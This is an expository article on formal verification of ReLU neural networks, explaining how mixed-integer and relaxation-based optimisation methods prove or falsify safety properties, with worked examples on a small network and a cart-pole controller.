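# Falsifying neural network safety properties by optimisation: the methods of Lomuscio and Maganti, Tjeng et al. and Raghunathan et al.

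## What does it mean to falsify a safety property by optimisation?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps, with coefficients that a computer has adjusted to fit a set of examples. Engineers use neural networks to classify images and control machines. A safety property is a claim about the network's outputs for every input in a given set, for instance that a controller never commands a force above some limit. Falsifying the property means finding one input in the set for which the claim is false.

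One way to look for such an input is by optimisation. An optimiser is a program that finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under stated constraints. If the constraints describe the network, the optimiser can search for the input that violates the property most. Any input that violates the property disproves it. If the optimiser establishes that even the worst input stays within the limit, the property is proved. This is why the method also belongs to the field of neural network verification.

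Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, wrote the network as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made such problems much faster to solve. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) instead used an optimisation over matrices to compute an upper bound on how badly a property can fail. Their method never produces an input that breaks the property.

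The usual alternative is to run the network on test examples. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, that the input space is effectively infinite, so no test set can cover it. Deliberate attacks test the network harder than ordinary examples do. But Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) warn in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that a given attack may fall far short of the best possible one. A network that withstands it can then look robust even though a stronger attack would have broken it.

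### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies an activation function to z. In most of what follows, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. A layer of these neurons computes max(Wx + b, 0), where x is the vector of inputs to the layer, W is the matrix of weights and b is the vector of biases. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

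A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same two neurons as the first hidden layer of a larger worked example. At the input (0.5, 0), both pre-activations are 0.5 and y is 1. At (0, 1), they are 1 and −1, so h2 is off and y is again 1.

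We can find the largest value of y with four calculations, one for each combination of the neurons being on or off. With both on, y = 2·x1, which has a maximum of 2, reached at (1, 0). With only h1 on, y = x1 + x2, which has a maximum of 2 at (1, 1). With only h2 on, y = x1 − x2, which has a maximum of 2 at (1, −1). With both off, y is 0. The true maximum is therefore 2, so the claim "y ≤ 1.5" is false, and the claims "y ≤ 2.2" and "y ≤ 2.5" are true.

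Each of these claims has the form that Liu and colleagues give for a property: if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y. Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs the claim covers, and Y is the set of permitted outputs.

For example, Lomuscio and Maganti trained a controller network to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Its two outputs are scores for pushing the cart to the right or to the left with a force of 10 newtons. In one of their properties, X contains the states in which the cart is near the centre of the track and almost still while the pole leans four to five degrees to the right. Y contains the output pairs in which the score for pushing right is at least 100 higher than the score for pushing left. This property limits the difference between two outputs. A simpler property would limit a single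 output, for example by setting a maximum steering angle.

For an image classifier, the usual safety property is that small changes to a given image do not change its label. The network gives every label a score and assigns the image the label with the highest score. Take an image x0 that the network labels correctly, and let X be the set of images that differ from x0 by at most ε in every pixel. This set is a box, called the l-infinity ball of radius ε around x0. Tjeng and colleagues also keep every pixel inside its valid range, for example from 0 to 1. Y is the set of outputs in which the correct label still has the highest score. An image in X that gets a different label is an adversarial example.

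In both cases a finite list of linear inequalities describes X and Y. The methods depend on this. An optimiser cannot use a vague requirement such as "the picture still looks like a seven to a person", because no such list describes it.

### Maximising the violation

To turn a property into an optimisation problem, one needs a number that measures how far an output lies outside the permitted set. For the claim "y ≤ d" the natural choice is y − d. It is positive when the claim fails and negative when there is room to spare. The problem is then:

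maximise f(x) − d over all x in X.

For the classifier, the violation is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right label. The property fails if any wrong label outscores the right one, so a verifier can also solve a separate problem for each wrong label.

*SpecRepair* (2021), a method for finding and removing violations, gives a rule for combining the parts of a property. In terms of violations, the rule is to take the largest where all the conditions must hold and the smallest where any one of them is enough. Some authors use the opposite sign, which is equivalent. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, minimise a "satisfaction function", which is negative exactly when the output breaks the property. The network has the property if and only if that minimum is not negative.

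A solver seldom finds the maximum immediately, so it computes lower and upper bounds and narrows the gap between them. Running the network on any input in X gives a lower bound, because the worst violation is at least as bad as the one at that input. An argument that covers all of X gives an upper bound. These bounds can lead to three results.

If some input in X has a positive violation, the property is false. That input is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network once, regardless of how the solver found it. If an upper bound on the violation over X is below zero, no counterexample exists in X, and the bound is a certificate that the property holds. For a claim with "≤", a bound of exactly zero is also enough. Otherwise, the solver has not found a violation but the upper bound still allows one, so the property remains undecided. An undecided result is not evidence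 that the network is unsafe.

We can see all of this on the small network by using interval arithmetic, the least computationally demanding way to get an upper bound. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. Since x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and their sum y is at most 4. Running the network once at (1, 0) gives y = 2. Together, the bound and this run give the following results.

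| Claim | Violation at (1, 0) | Upper bound on the violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | disproved by a counterexample |
| y ≤ 2.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | undecided (in fact true) |
| y ≤ 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | undecided (in fact true) |
| y ≤ 4.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | proved by a certificate |

More test inputs will never settle the two middle rows, because no input does worse than (1, 0). Only a better upper bound can.

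The word "falsification" often refers more narrowly to a search that works only from below, by testing individual inputs. *D4+* (2025), on adversarial driving manoeuvres, presents falsification as an alternative to verification for systems too large to verify. The tester picks an input, runs a simulation, computes the objective, and lets an optimisation algorithm pick the next input. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) applies a sampling search of this type to 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. On many of them it found a violation within a tenth of a second. On one network, it found a violating input in 96 of 100 runs. The other four runs found none although violating inputs existed, so failing to find a violation does not prove that the property holds. The mixed-integer methods, by contrast, can finish the search and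 rule out every remaining input.

### Why the maximum is hard to find

An optimisation problem is convex, roughly, when any point that is best among its neighbours is best overall. For a maximisation, this holds if the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the allowed set and the objective never curves upwards. Solvers handle many such problems reliably, even large ones.

The ReLU breaks this convexity. The equation h = max(z, 0) allows the pairs (z, h) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) but not their midpoint, (0, 1), because the ReLU of 0 is 0. The allowed pairs form a bent line, and a network combines many such constraints.

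This problem occurs even with two neurons. At the input (−0.5, 0) both pre-activations are −0.5, so y is 0, and it stays 0 under any small change to the input. The slope there is zero, so a method that follows the slope upward stops, although y reaches 2 elsewhere. This flat region covers a quarter of the input square.

The hand calculation above avoided the difficulty by splitting the problem into cases. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, so each case is easy. But two neurons give four cases, and each further neuron doubles the number. The pole-balancing controller of Lomuscio and Maganti has three hidden layers of 16 neurons, so it has 2^48 combinations, or about 281 trillion. Many of these cannot occur for any input, and a good solver discards large groups of them without checking each one. Still, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that finding the global optimum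 is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm for an NP-hard problem avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints, and efficient solvers exist for it. Each of the four cases above is a linear program. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, also requires some variables to be whole numbers. A MILP can describe a ReLU network exactly, because a variable that can only be 0 or 1 can record whether a neuron is on or off. But solving a MILP may again mean searching through the combinations.

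The other option is to solve a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and some extra ones. Its maximum is therefore a valid upper bound on the true maximum. Interval arithmetic is a very crude relaxation that keeps the range of each neuron but discards the fact that the neurons share their inputs. The value 4 requires h1 = 2 and h2 = 2, but h1 = 2 needs x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 needs x2 = −1, so no input produces both. A positive maximum in a relaxed problem is therefore not a counterexample, because it may come from a combination of values that the network cannot produce.

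### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is sound if it reports "the property holds" only when the property does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a real counterexample. A verifier that relies on a relaxation alone is typically sound but incomplete. Its bound may be too loose to certify a true property, which is why interval arithmetic failed to certify "y ≤ 2.2".

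The literature does not use these words uniformly. Boetius and colleagues call a search for counterexamples sound if the violations it reports are real, so an attack counts as "sound" in their vocabulary even though it can never prove a property. In the software that accompanies the survey by Liu and colleagues, some incomplete methods can return the status "violated" only because the bound is too loose. They then provide no violating input, and the property may still hold.

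Completeness also assumes unlimited time. Tjeng and colleagues say that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and settles only a fraction of its queries. A longer limit lets it settle more, whereas a relaxation that has already reached its optimum gains nothing from extra time. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 works, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) report that designers who want soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time usually have to give up one of them, and that more recent tools tend to give up completeness.

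### Where the three methods belong

Liu and colleagues sort verifiers into three groups by their basic idea. Reachability methods, of which interval arithmetic is the simplest example, push the whole input set through the network layer by layer and check whether the resulting output set stays inside Y. Optimisation methods try, in the survey's words, "to falsify the assertion", with the network as a constraint. Search methods split the problem up to look for a violating case, and they nearly always use reachability or optimisation to decide where to look. The groups overlap. For example, a MILP solver counts as an optimisation method, but it also searches over which neurons are on.

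The survey divides optimisation methods into primal and dual. In a primal method, the unknowns are the network's inputs and neuron values, so a solution contains an actual input. The survey lists two primal methods, which it calls NSVerify (Lomuscio and Maganti) and MIPVerify (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake), and marks both as complete. A dual method solves a companion problem in which the unknowns are multipliers on the constraints. Any allowed choice of multipliers gives an upper bound on the violation, and the solver looks for the choice that gives the lowest bound. Certify, the survey's name for the method of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, is a dual method. It handles networks with a single hidden layer, and the survey marks it as incomplete.

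The methods also differ in what they optimise, and not all of them maximise the violation. Lomuscio and Maganti set the objective to zero in their basic formulation, so they check only whether a violating input exists. Tjeng and colleagues also run this check, and in other experiments they look for the violating image closest to the original. Only Certify bounds the size of the violation itself. Accepting any counterexample has practical merit. When Boetius and colleagues repaired faulty networks by finding and removing violations, repair was consistently faster with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample than with one that searched for the worst.

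The two surveys disagree on one point, whether Certify is complete. Meng and colleagues also place all three methods under optimisation, but they write that semidefinite programming, the type of matrix optimisation behind Certify, can solve its encoding of a network with a guarantee of completeness. Liu and colleagues correctly class Certify as incomplete, as do Dvijotham and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues. Quadratic equations can describe a ReLU exactly, but they are not convex, and the semidefinite program is a relaxation of them.

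For the small network, every valid upper bound on y is at least 2. A bound of 2.1 would prove both "y ≤ 2.2" and "y ≤ 2.5", while a bound of 2.3 would prove only "y ≤ 2.5". No upper bound, however tight, can disprove "y ≤ 1.5". Disproving it requires an input that violates it, such as (1, 0), and a method like Certify does not supply one.

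## How did Lomuscio and Maganti turn a network into a mixed-integer program?

Lomuscio and Maganti search directly for an input that violates the property. They adapted their question from software verification, where engineers check whether a program can get from a given set of starting states into a bad state, such as one where two processes use a shared resource at the same time. For a network f, a set I of inputs replaces the starting states, and a set O of outputs replaces the bad states. O is reachable from I if f(x) is in O for some input x in I.

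To test a safety property this way, let I be the set X of inputs that the claim covers, and let O contain the outputs that the claim forbids. The property holds exactly when O is not reachable. A finite list of linear constraints must describe each set, so some properties need more than one query. If a steering output must stay between −1 and 1, the forbidden outputs are those above 1 and those below −1. Any list of linear constraints that covers both pieces also covers the permitted outputs between them, so the solver must check each piece in its own query.

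### Four constraints for each neuron

The network itself also has to become a list of linear constraints. The weighted sums are linear already, so only the ReLUs cause difficulty. Take one neuron with pre-activation z and output h, and give it an extra variable a that can only be 0 or 1, where 1 means that the neuron is on and 0 means that it is off. Let M be a large fixed number, known as a big-M constant. The encoding of the neuron is:

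h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ z + M(1 − a)

h ≤ M·a

When a = 1, the constraints describe the ReLU when it is on. The third line becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. Since h cannot be negative, neither can z. The fourth line becomes h ≤ M, which excludes nothing if M is large enough.

If a = 0, the fourth line becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0. The first line then becomes z ≤ 0, and the third becomes 0 ≤ z + M, which again excludes nothing if M is large enough. This is the ReLU when it is off. If z is exactly 0, a can be 0 or 1, but h is 0 either way.

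Lomuscio and Maganti write the constraints with a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is off, so δ = 1 − a. Liu and colleagues restate them with 1 meaning "on", the convention used here. The technique is older than either work. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses the same four constraints and cites optimisation textbooks for them. Lomuscio and Maganti's claimed contribution is a formal, layer-by-layer encoding with a single binary variable per neuron, and a proof that it answers the reachability question.

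### The reachability theorem

The complete program has three groups of constraints: those that define I, written in terms of the network's inputs; the four constraints for every ReLU; and those that define O, written in terms of the outputs. An output layer without a ReLU needs only an equation that sets each output equal to its weighted sum. Because the objective is the constant 0, every solution is as good as any other, and the solver can stop at the first one it finds. (In their experiments Lomuscio and Maganti instead minimised the sum of small tolerance terms, which they had added to allow for rounding.)

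Their theorem is that O is reachable from I if and only if this program has a solution. They sketch the proof briefly, and we fill in the details below.

First, suppose that O is reachable, so that some x in I has f(x) in O. Running the network on x gives a value for every variable in the program except a. Let a be 1 for each neuron whose pre-activation is positive and 0 for the others. By the two cases above, these values satisfy all four constraints at every neuron. They also satisfy the constraints for I and O, because x is in I and f(x) is in O. So the program has a solution.

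Conversely, if the program has a solution, the values of its input variables form a vector x in I. In the first hidden layer, the constraints force each h to equal max(z, 0), which is what the network computes from x. The next layer therefore receives the correct inputs, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the output. The output variables then equal f(x), and since they satisfy the constraints for O, x is a counterexample.

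Even if M is too small, any solution of the program is still a true run of the network, so the counterexample is real. But a small M can exclude inputs that the network accepts, and the solver may then report that no violation exists when there is one. Lomuscio and Maganti say only that M must be "sufficiently large". Liu and colleagues require M to be at least as large as the absolute value of every lower and upper limit on the neurons' values, and they classify the method as sound and complete only under that condition. The input set must therefore be bounded, since otherwise there may be no finite M that is large enough.

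Lomuscio and Maganti call their encoding a "linear program", although its binary variables make it a MILP, which is in general much harder to solve.

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, point out that finding a solution to such a program is easy without constraints on the output, because every allowed input gives one, and computing it takes one run of the network. In many other MILPs with big-M constraints, finding any solution at all is hard, whereas here the difficulty comes entirely from requiring a forbidden output.

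### The small network with M = 10

For the network with two hidden neurons, the claim "y ≤ 1.5" gives the following program. Find x1, x2, h1, h2 and y, and binary values a1 and a2, such that:

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 10(1 − a1), h1 ≤ 10·a1

h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 10(1 − a2), h2 ≤ 10·a2

y = h1 + h2

y ≥ 1.5

The input (1, 0) with a1 = a2 = 1 is a solution. Both pre-activations are 1, so the constraints on h1 are h1 ≥ 1, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ 1 and h1 ≤ 10, which leave only h1 = 1. The same holds for h2, so y = 2 and the claim is false. Setting a1 = 0 at this input would not work, because h1 would have to be at least 1 and at most 0.

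With a zero objective, the solver could also return another solution, such as (0.75, 0), where y is exactly 1.5. This satisfies the program but does not violate "y ≤ 1.5". Solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as y > 1.5, so a careful user sets a slightly higher bound, such as y ≥ 1.501, and runs the network on the returned input.

If we replace the last constraint with y ≥ 2.2, the program has no solution, because y is at most 2 in each of the four on/off cases. This proves the claim "y ≤ 2.2", which interval arithmetic left undecided. An M of 2 would have been large enough for these results, since both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2. An M of 0.5 would be too small, because it would exclude every input with a pre-activation above 0.5 or below −0.5. Then y could not exceed 1, and the solver would wrongly confirm "y ≤ 1.5".

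### Why a large M slows the search

MILP solvers usually search by branch and bound. The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is a linear program, and if it has no solution, neither does the original problem. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and treats each copy in the same way. The solver saves time whenever it can discard a copy without splitting it further.

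How often it can do so depends on M. When a can be a fraction, adding h ≤ z + M(1 − a) to h ≤ M·a gives 2h ≤ z + M, so the best upper limit on h is:

h ≤ (z + M)/2

With M = 10, the two neurons of the small network give

y = h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 10)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 10)/2 = x1 + 10 ≤ 11.

The relaxed program reaches this value at the input (1, 0), with a1 = a2 = 0.55 and h1 = h2 = 5.5. The true maximum is 2, and even interval arithmetic gave 4. For any M of 2 or more, the relaxed maximum is M + 1, so a larger M makes the bound looser.

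In the search for y ≥ 2.2, the relaxed maximum of 11 is above 2.2, so the solver has to split. The relaxed maximum is 7 with a1 = 1 and 6 with a1 = 0, so both copies need splitting again. The maximum falls to 2 or below only when both variables have whole values. The solver has solved seven linear programs without discarding any case early, whereas checking the four cases one by one would have taken four. The extra work is negligible for two neurons, but a search that never discards anything would take far too long for the 48 neurons of the cart-pole controller.

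Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the same reason for keeping M small and compute a separate constant for every neuron by interval arithmetic. In one test on a digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons, using these constants instead of M = 10,000 everywhere cut the solving time from 477.8 to 186.8 seconds. But on another query for the same network, the time rose from 516.8 to 763.9 seconds. Fischetti and Jo note that modern solvers already derive their own limits from the bounds on the inputs, which may explain the mixed result. A commercial solver would probably soon replace M = 10 in the small network with a smaller value. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake did much more to tighten the constants, as the next section explains.

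### Four questions about a pole-balancing controller

Lomuscio and Maganti first applied the encoding to their cart-pole controller. They had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good actions. Each of the controller's two scores is the predicted reward for pushing the cart in one direction. The track runs from −2.4 to 2.4, and a negative angle means the pole leans right.

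They wrote four specifications, each requiring the score for pushing right to exceed the score for pushing left by a set margin throughout a region of states. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searched the region for a state where the difference was smaller than that margin.

| Position | Speed | Angle (degrees) | Angular velocity | Margin | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 100 | no |
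| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −5 to −4 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 100 | no |
| −2 or less | −0.2 to 0.2 | −2 to −1.5 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 10 | no |
| −2 or less | −0.4 to 0.4 | −2 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 10 | yes |

With a margin of 100, the controller should push right when the pole is falling to the right. With a margin of 10, it should bring the cart back when the pole is close to upright but the cart has almost run out of track on the left.

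The top row contains a single state, so running the network once would have checked it without a solver. The next two rows are more valuable because they cover infinitely many states. The proof for positions of "−2 or less" presumably also relies on the track ending at −2.4, since the encoding needs a bounded input set.

In the largest range of angles, Gurobi returned a state of about (−2.0, −0.4, −0.15, 0.1). The cart is 2.0 to the left of the centre and still moving left, and the pole leans only 0.15 degrees to the right. Lomuscio and Maganti report that the controller pushes in the wrong direction here, and they note that the slight lean of the pole is a further reason to push right. The query alone would not have established this, because it is satisfied by any state in which the score for pushing right leads by less than 10. A controller that correctly pushed right with a lead of 5 would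 also have violated the specification. To see which way the controller pushes, one has to run the network on the state and compare the two scores. Lomuscio and Maganti recommend running the network to confirm the result.

They call this state a "bug" and stress that the solver found it in less than a second, whereas testing might have taken considerably longer. They do not report a test for comparison, and random sampling might also have found a violation quickly, since the controller has only four inputs. It is also unclear how much harm the wrong push would do, because the query covers one decision and the controller may correct the mistake at the next step. In a follow-up, *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues address this gap by analysing which states a controller and its environment can reach together over one or more steps.

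### How long the queries took

Lomuscio and Maganti also timed the method on five other networks, using a desktop computer with an Intel i7 processor. Three were for standard control exercises like the cart-pole (Mountain Car, Pendulum and Acrobot), one sorted news articles by topic (Reuters), and one recognised handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Problem | Layer sizes | Binary variables | Time (seconds) |
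|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 4 queries | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 31 to 42 | at most 0.04 |
| Mountain Car, 4 queries | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 115 to 118 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Pendulum, 4 queries | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 41 to 48 | 0.02 to 0.65 |
| Acrobot 1 (3 problems) | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 162 | 0.48 |
| Acrobot 2 (3 problems) | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 152 | 0.66 |
| Acrobot 3 | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 173 | 3.31 |
| Acrobot 4 | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 192 | 47.28 |
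| Reuters | 1000, 512, 46 | 526 | 40.30 |
| MNIST | 4608, 128, 10 | 128 | 8.54 |

These times are only a rough guide, because the paper's text and table do not match. According to the text, the Acrobot queries took up to 45 seconds, Reuters just under 45 and MNIST just over 2. The table also has ">0.01" for the quickest cart-pole query, which is probably a misprint for "<0.01".

The number of binary variables predicts running time poorly. The hardest Acrobot query has 11 per cent more binary variables than the one before it but took 14 times as long. Mountain Car has almost as many as MNIST, yet its queries finished in a few hundredths of a second. Lomuscio and Maganti say the two slow Acrobot queries required searching a large part of the state space. They list the size of that space among the main influences on running time, along with the numbers of variables and constraints.

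The Reuters and MNIST results are the least informative about safety, although they look the most impressive. In both cases Lomuscio and Maganti asked for an output that they already knew to be reachable, so the solver only had to find a solution, not prove that none existed. For Reuters they also fixed all but 50 of the 1,000 inputs. For MNIST they encoded only the layers after the convolutional part of the network, which processes the image. The 4,608 "inputs" in the table are the outputs of that part, and there may be no image that produces the values the solver finds. Lomuscio and Maganti say that reachability analysis does not apply to these two problems and that they included them only to measure how the method scales.

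For both classifiers they also left out the softmax, a final step that converts scores into probabilities. Leaving it out does not change which label ranks highest. Cheng and colleagues prove that one label is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α, so a linear constraint on the scores can replace the comparison of probabilities.

Lomuscio and Maganti conclude that their method handles more than 500 ReLUs "with ease". They contrast this with the 300 ReLUs in a linear-programming comparison published by the developers of Reluplex, a rival solver from the same year. They could not run both methods on the same problems because those used to test Reluplex were not public at the time. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska grouped the method with other constraint-based verifiers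 and objected that all of these could handle only a few hundred hidden neurons, while state-of-the-art networks had millions.

### Other encodings from the same year

Three other groups published mixed-integer encodings of ReLU networks in 2017. Their constraints are nearly the same, but they ask the solver different questions.

Cheng and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier lose confidence in a label, measuring a perturbation by the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. The solver searches over every input to which the network assigns the label with a chosen degree of confidence, and over every perturbation of that input. The result therefore describes the whole network rather than its behaviour around one image, but it is slow to compute. For a highway-driving network with only 70 hidden neurons, one computation took over 37 minutes, even with 360-way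 parallel processing.

Dutta and colleagues want the full range of an output. They prove, as a counterpart to Lomuscio and Maganti's theorem, that their program has a solution exactly when some input gives an output of at least u. Their tool, Sherlock, alternates between local search and solving this program. It starts from a random input and follows the slope of the network until it can climb no further. It then uses the MILP solver to look for an input whose output is at least 0.001 higher, and restarts the climb from there if it finds one. If no such input exists, the current value plus 0.001 is an upper bound on the maximum.

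The small network shows why the combination is useful. A climb from (−0.5, 0) stops at once with y = 0, because both neurons are off there and the slope is zero. The solver, given the constraint y ≥ 0.001, then returns an input outside the flat region, and the climb can continue from there to y = 2. A last query for y ≥ 2.001 has no solution, so the maximum is below 2.001.

Dutta and colleagues used Sherlock to find the output range of a controller with 500 hidden neurons and, in just under ten minutes, that of a network with two inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons. So the limit of a few hundred neurons is not absolute. But when they tested Sherlock on random networks with 10 inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, it solved 99 of 100 within its 20-minute time limit when 5 per cent of the weights were non-zero, and none when half were.

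Fischetti and Jo write each pre-activation as a difference of two non-negative numbers, z = h − s, and use the binary variable to force one of them to be zero. The neuron is off when h is zero and on when s is zero. They give the solver these rules as "if–then" constraints, which it converts into big-M form where necessary. They do not claim that the model is new. They use it to find the smallest change to an image of a digit that makes the network score a chosen wrong digit at least 20 per cent higher than any other. On a small network, changing two or three pixels was sometimes enough.

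They looked for the smallest change to an image that would cause a violation and required a proof that no smaller change would, which is harder than finding any violation. On a network with 24 hidden neurons, their solver did this for all 100 test images, in one second on average. On a network with 70 hidden neurons, it finished only 7 per cent of the images within five minutes each. This rose to 67 per cent after they computed tighter bounds on every neuron.

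## How did Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake make the search smaller?

Fischetti and Jo raised their success rate from 7 to 67 per cent by changing only the bounds on the neurons. Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier around this effect. They kept Lomuscio and Maganti's four constraints per neuron but replaced the single large constant M with a separate range for each neuron. They computed these ranges for the small set of inputs that a query covers, so many neurons turned out to be always on or always off. These neurons need no binary variable, so the solver has fewer cases to search.

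### Two limits in place of M

Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u for every input in X. If u is zero or less, the neuron is off throughout X and its output h is 0. If l is zero or more, the neuron is on throughout X and h = z. In both cases the neuron is stable, and one equation describes it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and its encoding is:

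h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

h ≤ u·a

The first two lines are the same as before. In the last two, −l and u replace M. As long as z always stays between l and u, these constants are large enough and the encoding is exact. The user no longer has to guess how large M should be.

The smaller constants pay off when the solver relaxes the problem and lets a be a fraction. The fourth line then says that a is at least h/u. Because l is negative, the third line is least strict when a is as small as possible, so we can put a = h/u into it. Rearranging gives:

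h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0), so the relaxation is called the triangle relaxation.

No convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter if l and u are all we know about z. The three corners are real input-output pairs of the ReLU, so any relaxation must contain them. A convex relaxation must also contain every point between them, which makes up the whole triangle. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, call an encoding with this property "sharp". They show that this one is also "ideal", meaning that a is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed set.

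Separate limits help most when the range is lopsided. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 9, the triangle allows h to be at most 0.9 at z = 0. An encoding with one constant for both sides needs M = 9, which allows h to be as high as (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 at the same point. According to Tjeng and colleagues, Fischetti and Jo's was the only earlier mixed-integer verifier to use separate limits.

In a real network, z is a weighted sum of other variables, but the triangle does not use this fact. In the small network, the first neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2). At the input (1, −1) its pre-activation is 0, so its output is 0, yet the triangle allows an output of 1. This neuron is a special case of a general example from Anderson and colleagues. If a neuron adds up n inputs that each range from −γ to γ, where n is even, the error can reach γn/2, so it grows with the number of inputs. They derive extra constraints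 that remove this error for a single neuron. In the small network, two such constraints are h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding them gives y ≤ 2 without any search.

### Five linear programs for the small network

Tjeng and colleagues did not use those extra constraints, so their encoding does need a search here. Both pre-activations of the small network lie between −2 and 2, and the triangle gives h ≤ (z + 2)/2 for each neuron. The relaxed bound on the output is then:

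y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The bound was 11 with M = 10 and 4 with interval arithmetic. The two ranges happen to be symmetric, so the improvement comes entirely from the smaller constant, and M = 2 would have given the same bound as interval arithmetic.

A bound of 3 does not prove the claim "y ≤ 2.5", so the solver has to branch:

| Variables fixed | Relaxed maximum of y | Next step |
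|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | split on a1 |
| a1 = 0 | 2 | discard |
| a1 = 1 | 3 | split on a2 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 0 | 2 | discard |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | 2 | discard |

With a1 = 0, the first neuron contributes nothing and the second contributes at most 2, so no violation is possible. With a1 = 1, h1 equals x1 + x2, and the relaxed maximum of 3 occurs at the input (1, 1). There h1 is 2, as in the real network, but the relaxation allows h2 to be 1 although its true value is 0. Fixing a2 at 0 or 1 removes this error, and the maximum is 2 in both cases.

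The solver proved the claim with five linear programs instead of the seven needed with M = 10. It discarded the case a1 = 0 without splitting it. In a network with 48 unstable neurons, discarding a branch after fixing only one of them would remove 2^47 combinations.

### Finding the limits

Tight limits take time to compute. Tjeng and colleagues distinguish the build time, which the verifier spends on finding l and u, from the solve time, which it spends on the main search. More effort on the first usually reduces the second. Their method, progressive bound tightening, starts with the cheapest calculation and continues only if a better limit could still improve the encoding. It works through the network layer by layer and treats each neuron as follows:

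1. Compute an upper limit on z by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or less, the neuron is always off, and the calculation stops.
2. Compute a lower limit in the same way. If it is zero or more, the neuron is always on, and the calculation stops.
3. If the sign of z is still undecided, maximise z with a linear program that contains the input set and the relaxed encodings of the earlier neurons. Stop if the result is zero or less.
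4. Minimise z under the same constraints. Stop if the result is zero or more. Otherwise, give the neuron a binary variable and use the best limits found as l and u.

The linear programs are unnecessary in the first hidden layer, because the inputs in a box vary independently and interval arithmetic already gives the best possible limits. In later layers, interval arithmetic often gives limits that are too wide, because it doesn't account for the inputs that neurons share.

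For example, if we add a neuron ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3.5) to the small network, interval arithmetic bounds h1 + h2 between 0 and 4. The new pre-activation then lies between −3.5 and 0.5, so its sign is undecided. The linear program lowers the upper bound on h1 + h2 to 3. The pre-activation is then at most −0.5, so the neuron is always off and needs no binary variable. If the constant were 4.5 instead of 3.5, interval arithmetic would prove that the neuron is always off, and the linear program would not run.

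Stopping early does not weaken the encoding. Once we know that a neuron is always off, h = 0 whether its highest pre-activation is −0.5 or −5.

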